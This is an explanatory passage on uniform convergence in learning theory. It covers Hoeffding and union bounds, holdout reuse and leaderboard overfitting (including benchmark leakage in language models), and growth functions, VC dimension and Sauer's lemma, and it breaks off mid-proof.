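# Uniform convergence of held-out loss to population loss: growth functions, VC dimension and union bounds across several data sources

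## What does it mean for held-out loss to match population loss?

Uniform convergence is a concept from probability theory and statistical learning theory, which studies when conclusions from a finite set of examples hold for cases outside it. A model's developer can compute its average error on the examples at hand. The average error over the whole population those examples came from is usually what matters, but nobody can compute it directly. Uniform convergence means that a single sample gives a close estimate of the population error for every model in some collection at once, including whichever one the developer ends up using.

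Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved the first theorem of this kind in 1933. They showed that a large enough sample of numbers gives a good estimate of the share of the population at or below t, for every threshold t simultaneously. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis announced general conditions for uniform convergence in a three-page paper in 1968 and published full proofs in 1971, in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. They had machine learning in mind from the start, writing in 1968 that a uniform law "is necessary in the construction of learning algorithms" (quoted in Bottou's *In hindsight*).

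An example is an input together with its correct label, such as one day's weather readings and whether it rained. A model h (here a classifier) predicts a label for each input. Its 0-1 loss on an example is 0 if the prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong. Examples come from a probability distribution over input-label pairs, and the developer does not know this distribution. The population loss L(h) is the expected loss of h on a fresh example from the distribution, so under 0-1 loss it is the probability that h gets the next example wrong. The held-out loss L̂(h) is the average loss of h on n examples that were not used to train it. Textbooks also call L(h) the true error or the risk, and L̂(h) the test error or the empirical risk.

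Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, considers a classifier that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100, so its held-out loss is 0.38. Its population loss could still be 0.5, but that would require a lucky sample, and we can use the theory to calculate how unlikely such a sample is.

Held-out loss can match population loss only under the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same distribution and no draw influences another. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the example of digits handwritten by many different people, whose images are close enough to an independent sample of all handwritten digits. Their counterexample is chemical compounds with known medical effects, which are not a fair sample of compounds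 because laboratory tests are expensive and chemists choose carefully what to test. Rain is somewhere in between, since consecutive days resemble each other but well-separated days mostly do not. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his model. Beyond i.i.d. sampling, the theory assumes nothing about the distribution.

Saying that L̂(h) matches L(h) then requires two numbers. The accuracy ε is the largest gap between them that the developer will tolerate. The failure probability δ is the probability with which the gap is allowed to exceed ε. This probability is over the draw of the data. If the draw were repeated, the sample and L̂(h) would change, but the model and L(h) would not. Neither ε nor δ can be zero in general. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty, but a visitor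 happens to taste only bad ones. A larger sample makes this less likely but still possible.

### One model

If we choose a model h without using the held-out examples, its losses on them are n independent random variables with mean L(h). Variances of independent variables add, so the sum of the losses has n times the variance of one loss and √n times its standard deviation. Dividing the sum by n gives the average, L̂(h), whose standard deviation is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single loss. The errors partly cancel, but halving the standard deviation takes four times as many examples. For 0-1 loss, σ² equals L(h)(1 − L(h)), which is at most 1/4, so the standard deviation of L̂(h) is at most 0.5/√n.

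A standard deviation is not yet a guarantee. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 provides one, valid at every sample size and for any loss between 0 and 1:

P(|L̂(h) − L(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For the proof, let S be the sum of (loss − L(h)) over the n examples. Then L̂(h) exceeds L(h) by at least ε exactly when S ≥ nε.

1. For any λ > 0, S ≥ nε is the same event as exp(λS) ≥ exp(λnε). A nonnegative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level, which gives P(S ≥ nε) ≤ exp(−λnε) · E[exp(λS)].
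2. By independence, the mean of exp(λS) is a product of n factors, one per example. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), because a single loss lies between 0 and 1.
3. The exponent is now at most −λnε + nλ²/8. It is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals −2nε².

The same argument for undershooting adds a second term of equal size, hence the factor 2. (If the loss ranges over an interval of width w instead of 1, the exponent becomes −2nε²/w², and the sample size grows by a factor of w².)

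Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = δ = 0.05, ln 40 is about 3.689, and dividing by 0.005 gives 737.8, so 738 examples are enough. Halving ε to 0.025 raises the requirement to 2,952, while halving δ to 0.025 raises it only to 877. The formula does not depend on the model's complexity, so the same 738 examples are enough for a one-line rule or a neural network with billions of weights, provided nobody used those examples to build or choose the model.

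Hoeffding's inequality is somewhat cautious because it has to hold for every distribution. For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* gets a sample size of 10,000 from the normal approximation, which is strictly correct only as n goes to infinity, and about 15,000 from a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality. The two-sided formula above gives 18,445. For the "no rain" classifier, which made 38 errors on 100 examples, Langford obtains an interval for L(h) at δ = 0.1 of 0.26 to 0.50 from the Hoeffding-type formula and 0.30 to 0.47 from an exact binomial calculation. The exact interval excludes 0.5, which the Hoeffding-type interval only just includes.

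### Many models at once

If we evaluate a thousand models on the same held-out set and pick the best, its held-out loss may be well below its population loss. Abu-Mostafa (2012) illustrates this with coins in a Caltech lecture, *Is Learning Feasible?* A fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads every time with probability 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. Among a thousand fair coins tossed ten times each, the probability that at least one comes up heads every time is about 62%. If each coin represents a classifier that guesses labels at random, and heads represents a correct guess, then every classifier has population loss 0.5, but at least one will more likely than not label all ten examples correctly.

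Ten examples is a small sample, but the effect persists with 738. By Hoeffding's inequality, each guesser's held-out loss is then within 0.05 of its population loss with probability at least 95%. For random guessers, the actual probability is above 99%. Among a thousand of them, though, about seven will miss by more than 0.05, and the lowest held-out loss will typically be around 0.44. Almost every estimate is accurate, but the lowest is not, because picking the lowest score favours models that were unusually lucky.

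The distinction is one of where the words "for every model" stand. The weaker guarantee holds for each model separately:

for every h in H: P(|L̂(h) − L(h)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here H, the hypothesis class, is the set of classifiers under consideration. Different models may fail on different samples, so the chance that some model fails can be far above δ. Uniform convergence puts the quantifier inside the probability:

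P(for every h in H: |L̂(h) − L(h)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Under the second guarantee, a developer can pick any member of H by any rule, and the estimate for that member is still within ε of its population loss unless the sample was one of the bad ones.

For a finite class, the union bound turns the weaker guarantee into the stronger one. It states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts each outcome where any of them happens at least once, and more than once where several happen together. The events don't need to be independent, which matters here because all the models are evaluated on the same sample. With the coins, the sum is 1,000/1,024, or 98%, well above the true probability of 62%.

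Let H contain M models, and let the k-th event be that model k has a gap of at least ε. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of each event by 2 exp(−2nε²), so

P(some h in H has |L̂(h) − L(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2M exp(−2nε²)

and the right-hand side is at most δ as soon as

n ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

For a thousand models with ε = δ = 0.05, ln 40,000 is about 10.597, so the requirement is 2,120 examples, less than three times the number required for one model.

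| Number of models M | Examples for ε = 0.05 | Examples for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 18,445 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 52,984 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 | 87,522 |

All entries use δ = 0.05. At ε = 0.05, each tenfold increase in M adds about 461 examples, exactly as many as a tenfold cut in δ. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of models, as *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) notes. That paper also extends the theory for real-valued functions.

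The logarithm comes from the exponential in Hoeffding's inequality. Because the bound on each model's failure probability shrinks exponentially with n, a few more examples are enough to cover many more models. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, bounds the failure probability for one model by 1/(4nε²). At ε = δ = 0.05, this requires 2,000 examples for one model, and a union bound over a thousand models raises the requirement to two million.

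The union bound is loosest when the models resemble each other. If all thousand were copies of one classifier, any sample that put one model's held-out loss far from its population loss would do the same for all of them, and 738 examples would be enough. Real collections of models also tend to be similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that models for ImageNet, a widely used image-recognition benchmark, agree in their predictions much more than their accuracy alone would imply, and proves a tighter bound that accounts for this similarity.

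### Training loss under the same formula

The formula holds for an average loss over n i.i.d. examples and a list of M models, if the list does not depend on those examples. The derivation does not involve training, so it makes no difference whether the average is called a training loss or a held-out loss.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe a classifier that shows what goes wrong when the condition fails. Inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 otherwise. The classifier returns the memorised label for each training input and +1 for any other input, so its training loss is 0. A fresh input is practically never in the training set, so the classifier is wrong on every fresh input below 0.5, and its population loss is 1/2.

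The training loss of 0 does not contradict Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the classifier to be fixed before the sample is drawn. If the table of memorised points is fixed in advance, the sample will contain none of those points, and the loss on it will be close to the population loss of 1/2. The training loss is 0 because the table was copied from the same sample used to compute the loss. On 738 new examples, the same classifier's loss will be within 0.05 of 1/2 with probability at least 95%.

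The condition can hold for training data too. Suppose a developer writes down a thousand rules, then draws 2,120 examples and keeps the rule with the fewest mistakes on them. With probability at least 95%, the training loss of that rule is within 0.05 of its population loss, even though the developer used the same examples to choose the rule and to score it. This works because the rules were fixed before the examples were drawn, and the guarantee covers all thousand of them.

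Strictly, "beforehand" means that the candidates are independent of the held-out set, not that they were chosen before it was drawn. *Understanding Machine Learning* treats the common case in which a developer trains several models on one set of examples and compares them on another. The list of candidates is random because it depends on the training set, but it is independent of the held-out set, so the bound for M models applies unchanged. The bound stops applying once someone uses the held-out results to design further candidates.

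### When the list is infinite

M is infinite for most classes of interest. Even a simple class, such as the rules that predict rain when the humidity exceeds a threshold t, contains one classifier for every real number t. The right-hand side of the union bound is then infinite for every n, so no sample size satisfies the requirement.

The finite formula can still be applied in practice, because computers do not store real numbers exactly. A threshold stored in 64 bits can take at most 2⁶⁴ values, and with M = 2⁶⁴ and ε = δ = 0.05 the formula gives 9,611 examples. *Understanding Machine Learning* offers this as a rough estimate and notes the drawback that it depends on how the machine represents numbers. Storing the same threshold in 32 bits reduces the requirement to 5,174 examples, although the problem of predicting rain from humidity has hardly changed.

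The Glivenko–Cantelli theorem gives uniform convergence for all thresholds without rounding, even though there are infinitely many. But Vapnik and Chervonenkis open their paper by warning that uniform convergence can fail even in the simplest examples. It fails for the class of all memorising classifiers, which contains, for every possible sample, a classifier with loss 0 on that sample and population loss 1/2. This class and the class of thresholds are both infinite, so the number of classifiers cannot explain the difference. Two thresholds with no sampled humidity between them give identical predictions on the sample, which suggests counting the distinct patterns of predictions on a finite sample instead.

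## What happens when the same held-out set is used to choose between models?

A developer can use a held-out set to score one finished model (which takes 738 examples at ε = δ = 0.05) or to pick the best from a list fixed in advance (2,120 for a list of a thousand). But developers often work in rounds, adjusting a model in light of its score and then scoring it again, and may continue for months. From the second round on, the model's design depends on the held-out examples.

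The union bound over M models does not cover a developer who uses earlier scores to choose the next model, because each term in its sum assumes a model that does not depend on the held-out set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) formalises this setting by treating the t-th model as a function of the earlier models and their scores. Suppose a developer tries one design next if the first model's loss is below 0.3, and another design otherwise. The developer scores only two models, but the sum has to include all three that could have been scored. The number of possible models can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

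### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that exploits this growth. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the inputs, so every classifier has a population loss of exactly 1/2. The attacker sees scores but no held-out labels, and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw k classifiers that label every input at random, and submit each one for scoring on the n held-out examples.
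2. Flip every classifier that gets fewer than half of the examples right, so that it predicts the opposite label everywhere.
3. Combine the k classifiers into one by majority vote.

(Blum and Hardt discard the low scorers instead of flipping them, which changes only the constant.)

Each random classifier's held-out accuracy, the share of examples it gets right, has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 0.5/√n. Its average distance from 1/2 is about 0.4/√n. After the flips, every classifier's held-out accuracy is at least 1/2, so each is right on a given held-out example with probability about 1/2 + 0.4/√n. For n = 738, that is only 51.5%.

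The vote adds up these small advantages. On any one held-out example, the k votes are independent, so the number of correct votes exceeds k/2 by 0.4k/√n on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.5√k. The average lead is therefore 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations. When k is well below n, the normal approximation gives

held-out accuracy of the majority vote ≈ 1/2 + 0.32 √(k/n)

The true accuracy is still 1/2, because the labels are coin flips. With 738 examples and 101 random classifiers, the majority vote gets about 62% of the held-out examples right. If the attacker had fixed all 102 models in advance, the union bound would have limited the gap between held-out and true accuracy to 0.075 with 95% probability, but the actual gap is about 0.12.

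Blum and Hardt tested the attack on the scoring rules of Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. They generated 12,000 random labels and used 4,000 of them for the public leaderboard. The final submission had a public loss well below 1/2, but its loss on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 1/2.

### Counting the models that could have come up

The attack does not contradict uniform convergence. The attacker draws the k random classifiers before seeing any scores, and then uses only k yes-or-no answers from the held-out set: whether each classifier scored below one half. Each pattern of answers leads to one majority vote. There are therefore at most 2^k possible final classifiers, and the random draw fixes all of them before the first score comes back. Putting M = 2^k into the finite-class bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every one of them is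 at most

√((k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

For large k, the bound is about 0.59√(k/n), less than twice the gap the attack produces. With 738 examples and k = 101, the bound is 0.22, well above the observed gap of 0.12. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 for all 2^101 majority votes would take 14,740 examples, compared with 1,663 for 102 models fixed in advance.

So M has to be the number of models that the developer could have ended up with, not just the number scored. If a sample is large enough for uniform convergence over a whole class, any way of choosing within that class is safe, including a deliberate attack. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, also say that it does not matter whether the analyst chooses adaptively if the class has bounded complexity. But someone has to specify the class beforehand, and a competition organiser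 usually knows neither which learning algorithms the participants will use nor how many submissions they will make.

Without a known class of models, we can count the possible feedback instead. If a developer has received k bits of information about the held-out set, any fixed strategy can lead to at most 2^k possible next models. An exact 0-1 score on n examples can take n + 1 values, so k scores allow up to (n + 1)^k combinations. The logarithm of this number is k ln(n + 1), so the number of examples required grows roughly in proportion to k, whereas for a list of k models fixed in advance it grows only with ln k.

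### Two ways to limit the feedback

In Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, the developer can use the training set freely but can access the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. When the developer submits a model, Thresholdout compares the model's training loss with its held-out loss. If they differ by less than a threshold (0.01, for example, plus some random noise), it returns the training loss, and the developer learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out loss with noise added and deducts one from a budget B. Once the budget runs out, it returns nothing.

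The noise makes Thresholdout differentially private, which means that replacing any one held-out example would barely change the probabilities of its answers. A model built from these answers can't depend much on the particular held-out examples, so its held-out loss stays close to its population loss.

For m models, error ε and failure probability δ, the required number of held-out examples is of order

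(ln(m/δ) / ε²) · √B

up to a further logarithmic factor. The first factor is what a list of m models fixed in advance would need anyway. The price of adaptivity is √B, and B only has to cover the occasions when the training loss was misleading. According to *The Generic Holdout*, n examples support exponentially many queries (in n) without adaptivity and only linearly many under naive adaptive use, and the reusable holdout raises the latter to quadratically many.

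The constants are very large, however. For a thousand models, ε = δ = 0.05 and a budget of one, the explicit theorem requires about 6.9 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these constants for direct use, and chose much less cautious settings for their own experiment. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets, then combined the 500 most strongly correlated by vote. This procedure works in the same way as the majority-vote attack, although it resembles routine variable selection. The resulting classifier correctly labelled over 63% of the held-out examples and about 50% of fresh ones. When the analyst used the held-out set through Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy was off by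 at most about 0.04, the threshold in that experiment. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes were truly correlated with the label, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism is for leaderboards, where only the best score so far has to be accurate. If a new submission's held-out loss is lower than the best published loss by more than a step size η, the Ladder publishes the new loss, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the best published loss.

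The error bound comes from the same kind of counting as before. A loss between 0 and 1 can improve by η only about 1/η times. To describe everything a participant has seen after k submissions, it is enough to list which submissions set a new best and what their scores were, which takes roughly (1/η) log(k/η) bits. A union bound over all the models that this much feedback could lead to gives a sampling error of order √(log(k/η)/(ηn)). The step size itself adds an error of up to η. Choosing η to make the two equal gives a total error of order

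(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On a leaderboard that publishes every score, the attack causes an error of order √(k/n), so going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the error by ten. The same increase barely raises the Ladder's error bound. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below order √(log k / n), even for submissions fixed in advance.

They also devised a version that replaces the fixed step with a significance test, and replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition through it. The ranking hardly changed, and the few swaps among the top ten were not statistically significant. But the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports that the Ladder's leaderboard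 overfits severely when the sample is small.

### How much overfitting happens in practice?

By 2019, researchers had been reusing the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, for almost a decade. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested existing models on new images for both benchmarks, collected by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop. The rest had to come from adaptation to the old test set or from a difference between the old and new images, and a single model's results aren't enough to separate the two.

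Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set, so if adaptation were the cause, they should have lost more accuracy on the new images. They lost slightly less. AlexNet, from 2012, fell by 12.5 points on ImageNet, and the best model tested fell by 10.7. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

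Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner test because most of them randomly split the test set into a public part, used to give participants scores, and a private part, used for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In the 34 scored by accuracy, the average difference was mostly within two percentage points and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger differences, but one of these had a non-random split, and the other four had very small test sets or data from only a few people.

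The largest of the accuracy competitions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. With that many submissions, the majority-vote attack would open a gap of about 12 points on coin-flip labels. Public and private scores in the competition stayed close, even among the top tenth of submissions. In many competitions the gaps were larger than chance would explain, especially near the top, but typically below one point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

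Participants who optimize for the public score can still overfit to it. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a Kaggle competition on Higgs boson data that adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. Most participants don't behave like this, and Blum and Hardt suggest that someone who reacts only to clear improvements over the previous best is effectively running the Ladder. Another likely reason heavy reuse did so little harm on ImageNet is that the models are similar to one another.

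### Language-model benchmarks

A language model's training data can include the test questions. This leakage is a different problem from reusing scores, because the examples are no longer held out. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, can score well on a public leaderboard after overfitting to the test sets. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) studied 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have not been fine-tuned, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. Giving no credit for these items changed the ranking of the models.

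*VeRA* (2026) compared 16 models on well-known benchmark problems and on fresh variants of them. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, average accuracy was 14.2 points lower on the fresh variants (95% confidence interval 11.4 to 17.0), and every model did worse. Only hard, widely circulated problem sets showed such a drop, and the drop was twice as large for the year whose problems had circulated longer. Unlike the ImageNet result, this points to familiarity with the particular test items. Leakage is the more natural explanation, but the comparison cannot rule out tuning against the scores.

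Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The union bound would cover this selection if the variants were fixed in advance and outsiders knew how many there were. For 27 equally good variants with independent errors, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average.

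Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so choosing the best of them inflates its score less than choosing among independent models would. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores correlate. They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant even before correcting for selection, so ordinary sampling error was the bigger problem. Their method assumes a fixed set of candidates and does not apply if a provider used benchmark scores to design new ones.

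Many language-model benchmarks publish a separate score for each task, which gives developers more feedback than a single ranking. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that track the best model under every possible weighting of the tasks. If the number of tasks is fixed, the number of test examples needed to keep the leaderboard accurate grows with log k for k submissions. Once the number of tasks is a large enough multiple of log k, it grows with √k, as it does when every adaptively chosen model must be scored accurately. With more tasks, many more submissions can be the best under some weighting, and each new best reveals something about the test set.

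To test this, Allouah and Duchi adapted the majority-vote attack to four real benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for sending each question to one of two language models, and the final submission followed the majority of the successful rules. The attacker made 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on the fourth. The final submission counted as a false winner if it came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score, this happened in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When it published the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the figure was 95.2%. On one benchmark, they also tried a Ladder-like rule, publishing only improvements of more than half a percentage point. This cut the share of false winners from 56% to 8% with a single overall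 score, but only from 93% to 67% with task scores. The experiments do not measure how often ordinary development leads to false winners.

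## How can an infinite set of classifiers be counted on a finite sample?

Two classifiers that agree on every example in a sample have the same held-out loss on it, however much they differ elsewhere. With two possible labels there are 2ⁿ ways to label n examples, so even an infinite class splits into at most 2ⁿ groups whose members agree on the whole sample. Replacing M with the number of groups in the finite-class bound requires a separate argument, which uses a second, imaginary sample called the ghost sample. Even if we could substitute 2ⁿ directly, the bound on the gap would be √((n ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)), which stays above 0.58 for every n. More examples help only if the number of labellings the class can produce grows more slowly than 2ⁿ.

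### Counting labellings

The growth function Π(n) is the largest number of different labellings that the class H can produce on any n points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis take the maximum over all samples of size n, so Π(n) depends on H but not on the distribution of the data.

A threshold rule predicts rain when the humidity exceeds t. If n different humidity readings are sorted from lowest to highest, raising t changes the labelling only when t reaches a reading. Three readings therefore have four possible labellings, 111, 011, 001 and 000 (where 1 stands for rain), and n readings have n + 1. On 738 readings, the infinitely many thresholds produce only 739 labellings. Storing t in 64 bits instead of 32 does not change this count.

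An interval rule predicts 1 between two numbers a and b and 0 outside them. On n sorted points, any 1s form one unbroken block. There are n(n+1)/2 ways to choose the block's start and end, and the labelling with no 1s adds one more, so Π(n) = n(n+1)/2 + 1.

Labellings by half-planes are harder to count, because a line can pass between scattered points in many directions. Vapnik and Chervonenkis count them by exchanging the roles of inputs and classifiers. They consider half-planes of the form x·φ ≥ 1, where x is the input, φ is a vector that specifies the half-plane, and x·φ = x₁φ₁ + x₂φ₂. For a fixed input x, a line separates the vectors φ that label it 1 from those that label it 0. The lines for n inputs divide the plane of all φ into regions, and two classifiers produce the same labelling exactly when their vectors lie in the same region.

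This turns the problem into counting regions. The n-th line crosses the earlier n − 1 lines in at most n − 1 points, which divide it into at most n pieces. Each piece cuts one existing region in two, so the line adds at most n regions. Starting from a single region, n lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) = n(n+1)/2 + 1 regions, the same number as for intervals.

The argument works in any number of dimensions k, with hyperplanes in place of lines. Let G(n, k) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can make. The n-th hyperplane is itself a space of k − 1 dimensions, which the other n − 1 cut into at most G(n−1, k−1) pieces, so

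G(n, k) = G(n−1, k) + G(n−1, k−1)

The solution is G(n, k) = C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k), where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n.

No half-plane of the form x·φ ≥ 1 contains the origin, because x·φ is 0 there. To count the labellings produced by all half-planes, we can move the origin to one of the n sample points. The half-planes that exclude this point can label the other n − 1 points in at most G(n−1, 2) ways. The half-planes that include it are the complements of those, so the total is at most 2G(n−1, 2), or n² − n + 2. For four points this gives 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those that separate one diagonal pair from the other.

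The count is not always this small. One of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's examples is the class of all open subsets of the segment from 0 to 1. For any n points and any labelling of them, we can put an open interval around each point labelled 1, small enough to avoid the other points. The union of these intervals is an open set that produces the labelling, so Π(n) = 2ⁿ for every n.

### From predictions to errors

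Uniform convergence concerns losses, but under 0-1 loss with two labels, a set of classifiers produces as many loss patterns on a sample as prediction patterns. For a fixed sample with its correct labels, a classifier's loss equals its prediction where the correct label is 0 and the flipped prediction where the correct label is 1. Flipping the same positions in every pattern can't make two different patterns equal, so the two counts are the same.

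Kandasamy, Kiefel and Salzer (2023), in *PAC bound in a finite VC class, Proof of Sauer's lemma*, illustrate this with the inputs −1 and 1, whose correct labels are 0 and 1. Rules that predict 1 at or above some threshold can produce the predictions 00, 01 and 11, with losses 01, 00 and 10 respectively.

With three or more labels, two different wrong predictions have the same loss, so there may be fewer error patterns than prediction patterns. *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026) explains that the VC dimension no longer determines whether a class is learnable in this setting. It proves a sharp counting bound based on a different dimension.

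### Shattering and VC dimension

H shatters a set of points if it can produce every labelling of them. The VC dimension d of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one. Equivalently, d is the largest n for which the growth function Π(n) equals 2ⁿ.

When H shatters a set of points, a classifier's low loss on some of them doesn't limit its loss on the rest. Suppose H shatters a set of 2n points, and the data distribution picks uniformly among them, each with a fixed correct label. A sample of n examples contains at most n of these points. H then includes a classifier that is right on every sampled point and wrong on all the others, so its held-out loss is 0 and its population loss is at least 1/2. The memorising classifier failed in the same way. If the VC dimension is infinite, H shatters a set of 2n points for every n, so for each sample size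 some distribution causes this failure, and no n can guarantee uniform convergence for all distributions.

To show that a class has VC dimension d, we find one set of d points that it shatters and prove that it shatters no set of d + 1 points. We don't need to check larger sets, because a class that shatters a set also shatters all its subsets.

A threshold rule can give a single reading either label. With two readings, it cannot predict rain for the lower one and no rain for the higher one, so d = 1. Intervals shatter any two points but cannot produce the labelling 101 on three, so d = 2. Half-planes shatter the corners of a triangle but produce at most 14 of the 16 labellings of any four points, so d = 3. They don't shatter three points on a straight line, since no half-plane contains the outer two without the middle one, but a dimension of at least 3 requires only one shattered set of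 three points.

*The Combinatorial Core of Learning* (Topics in Learning Theory, 2026) gives a short proof that rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides have VC dimension d = 4. If four points sit at the top, bottom, left and right of a diamond, each side of a rectangle can be moved to include or exclude one point without affecting the others. Choosing a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point from any five leaves at least one point over. Any rectangle that contains the chosen points also contains that point, so no rectangle can label it 0 and the rest 1.

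| Class | Π(n) | Π(10) | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | n + 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Intervals | n(n+1)/2 + 1 | 56 | 2 |
| Half-planes x·φ ≥ 1 | n(n+1)/2 + 1 | 56 | 2 |
| All half-planes | n² − n + 2 | 92 | 3 |
| All half-spaces in k dimensions | 2G(n−1, k) | depends on k | k + 1 |
| Open subsets of [0, 1] | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | infinite |

The entry for half-spaces follows from the count, because 2G(n−1, k) equals 2ⁿ exactly when n − 1 is at most k. Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, reaches the same result through linear algebra. A linear classifier with 1,000 input features therefore has VC dimension 1,001.

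A finite class of M classifiers can produce at most M labellings of a sample, so its VC dimension is at most log₂ M. The true value can be far lower. For thresholds stored in 64 bits, log₂ M is 64, but the VC dimension is 1.

### Why counting parameters is not enough

In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters in the rule. A threshold has one, an interval two and a rectangle four, while a linear classifier has one weight per feature plus an offset. The two numbers can differ for other rules. A rule that predicts 1 when x exceeds a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀₀₀ has a thousand parameters but VC dimension 1, because it is equivalent to a single threshold on x.

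The opposite case is more surprising. *Understanding Machine Learning* sets as an exercise a class with a single parameter θ and infinite VC dimension. Its classifiers predict 1 where sin(θx) is positive and 0 elsewhere. To see that this class shatters sets of every size, take the n points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, 1/2ⁿ and choose any labelling. Then:

1. Start with m = 1 and add 2^i for every point 1/2^i that should get the label 0.
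2. Set θ = πm. At the point 1/2^i, the classifier computes sin(πm/2^i).
3. This sine is positive when the whole part of m/2^i is even and negative when it is odd. (It is never zero, because m is odd.) The whole part is odd exactly when step 1 added 2^i, so every point gets the chosen label.

For example, to label 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 as 1, 0 and 1, we take m = 1 + 4 = 5. The sines of 5π/2, 5π/4 and 5π/8 are positive, negative and positive, as required.

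The binary digits of m store the labelling, and a real number can have as many digits as we like. If θ had only 64 bits, there would be at most 2⁶⁴ classifiers and the VC dimension would be at most 64. The class does not shatter every set. For example, no θ produces the labels 1, 1, 0, 1 on the points 1, 2, 3 and 4. The VC dimension is still infinite, because that only requires the class to shatter at least one set of every size.

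### Sauer's lemma

The VC dimension tells us where Π(n) stops being equal to 2ⁿ. It could conceivably stay just below 2ⁿ from then on, which would be of little use. Sauer's lemma rules this out. If H has VC dimension d, then for every n

Π(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

The right-hand side is G(n, d), the same sum as in the count of half-spaces. To prove the bound, we show by induction on n that if H shatters no d + 1 of some n points, it produces at most G(n, d) labellings of them.

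1. With no points at all, there is one (empty) labelling, and G(0, d) = 1. If d = 0, H cannot give any single point both labels, so all its classifiers agree on every point. There is again one labelling, and G(n, 0) = 1.
2. Now let n and d be at least 1, and assume the claim for n − 1 points. Remove one point x. Each labelling that H produces on the other n − 1 points extends to x in either one way or two. If a labellings have one extension and b have two, H produces a + 2b labellings of all n points. We can write this as (a + b) + b.
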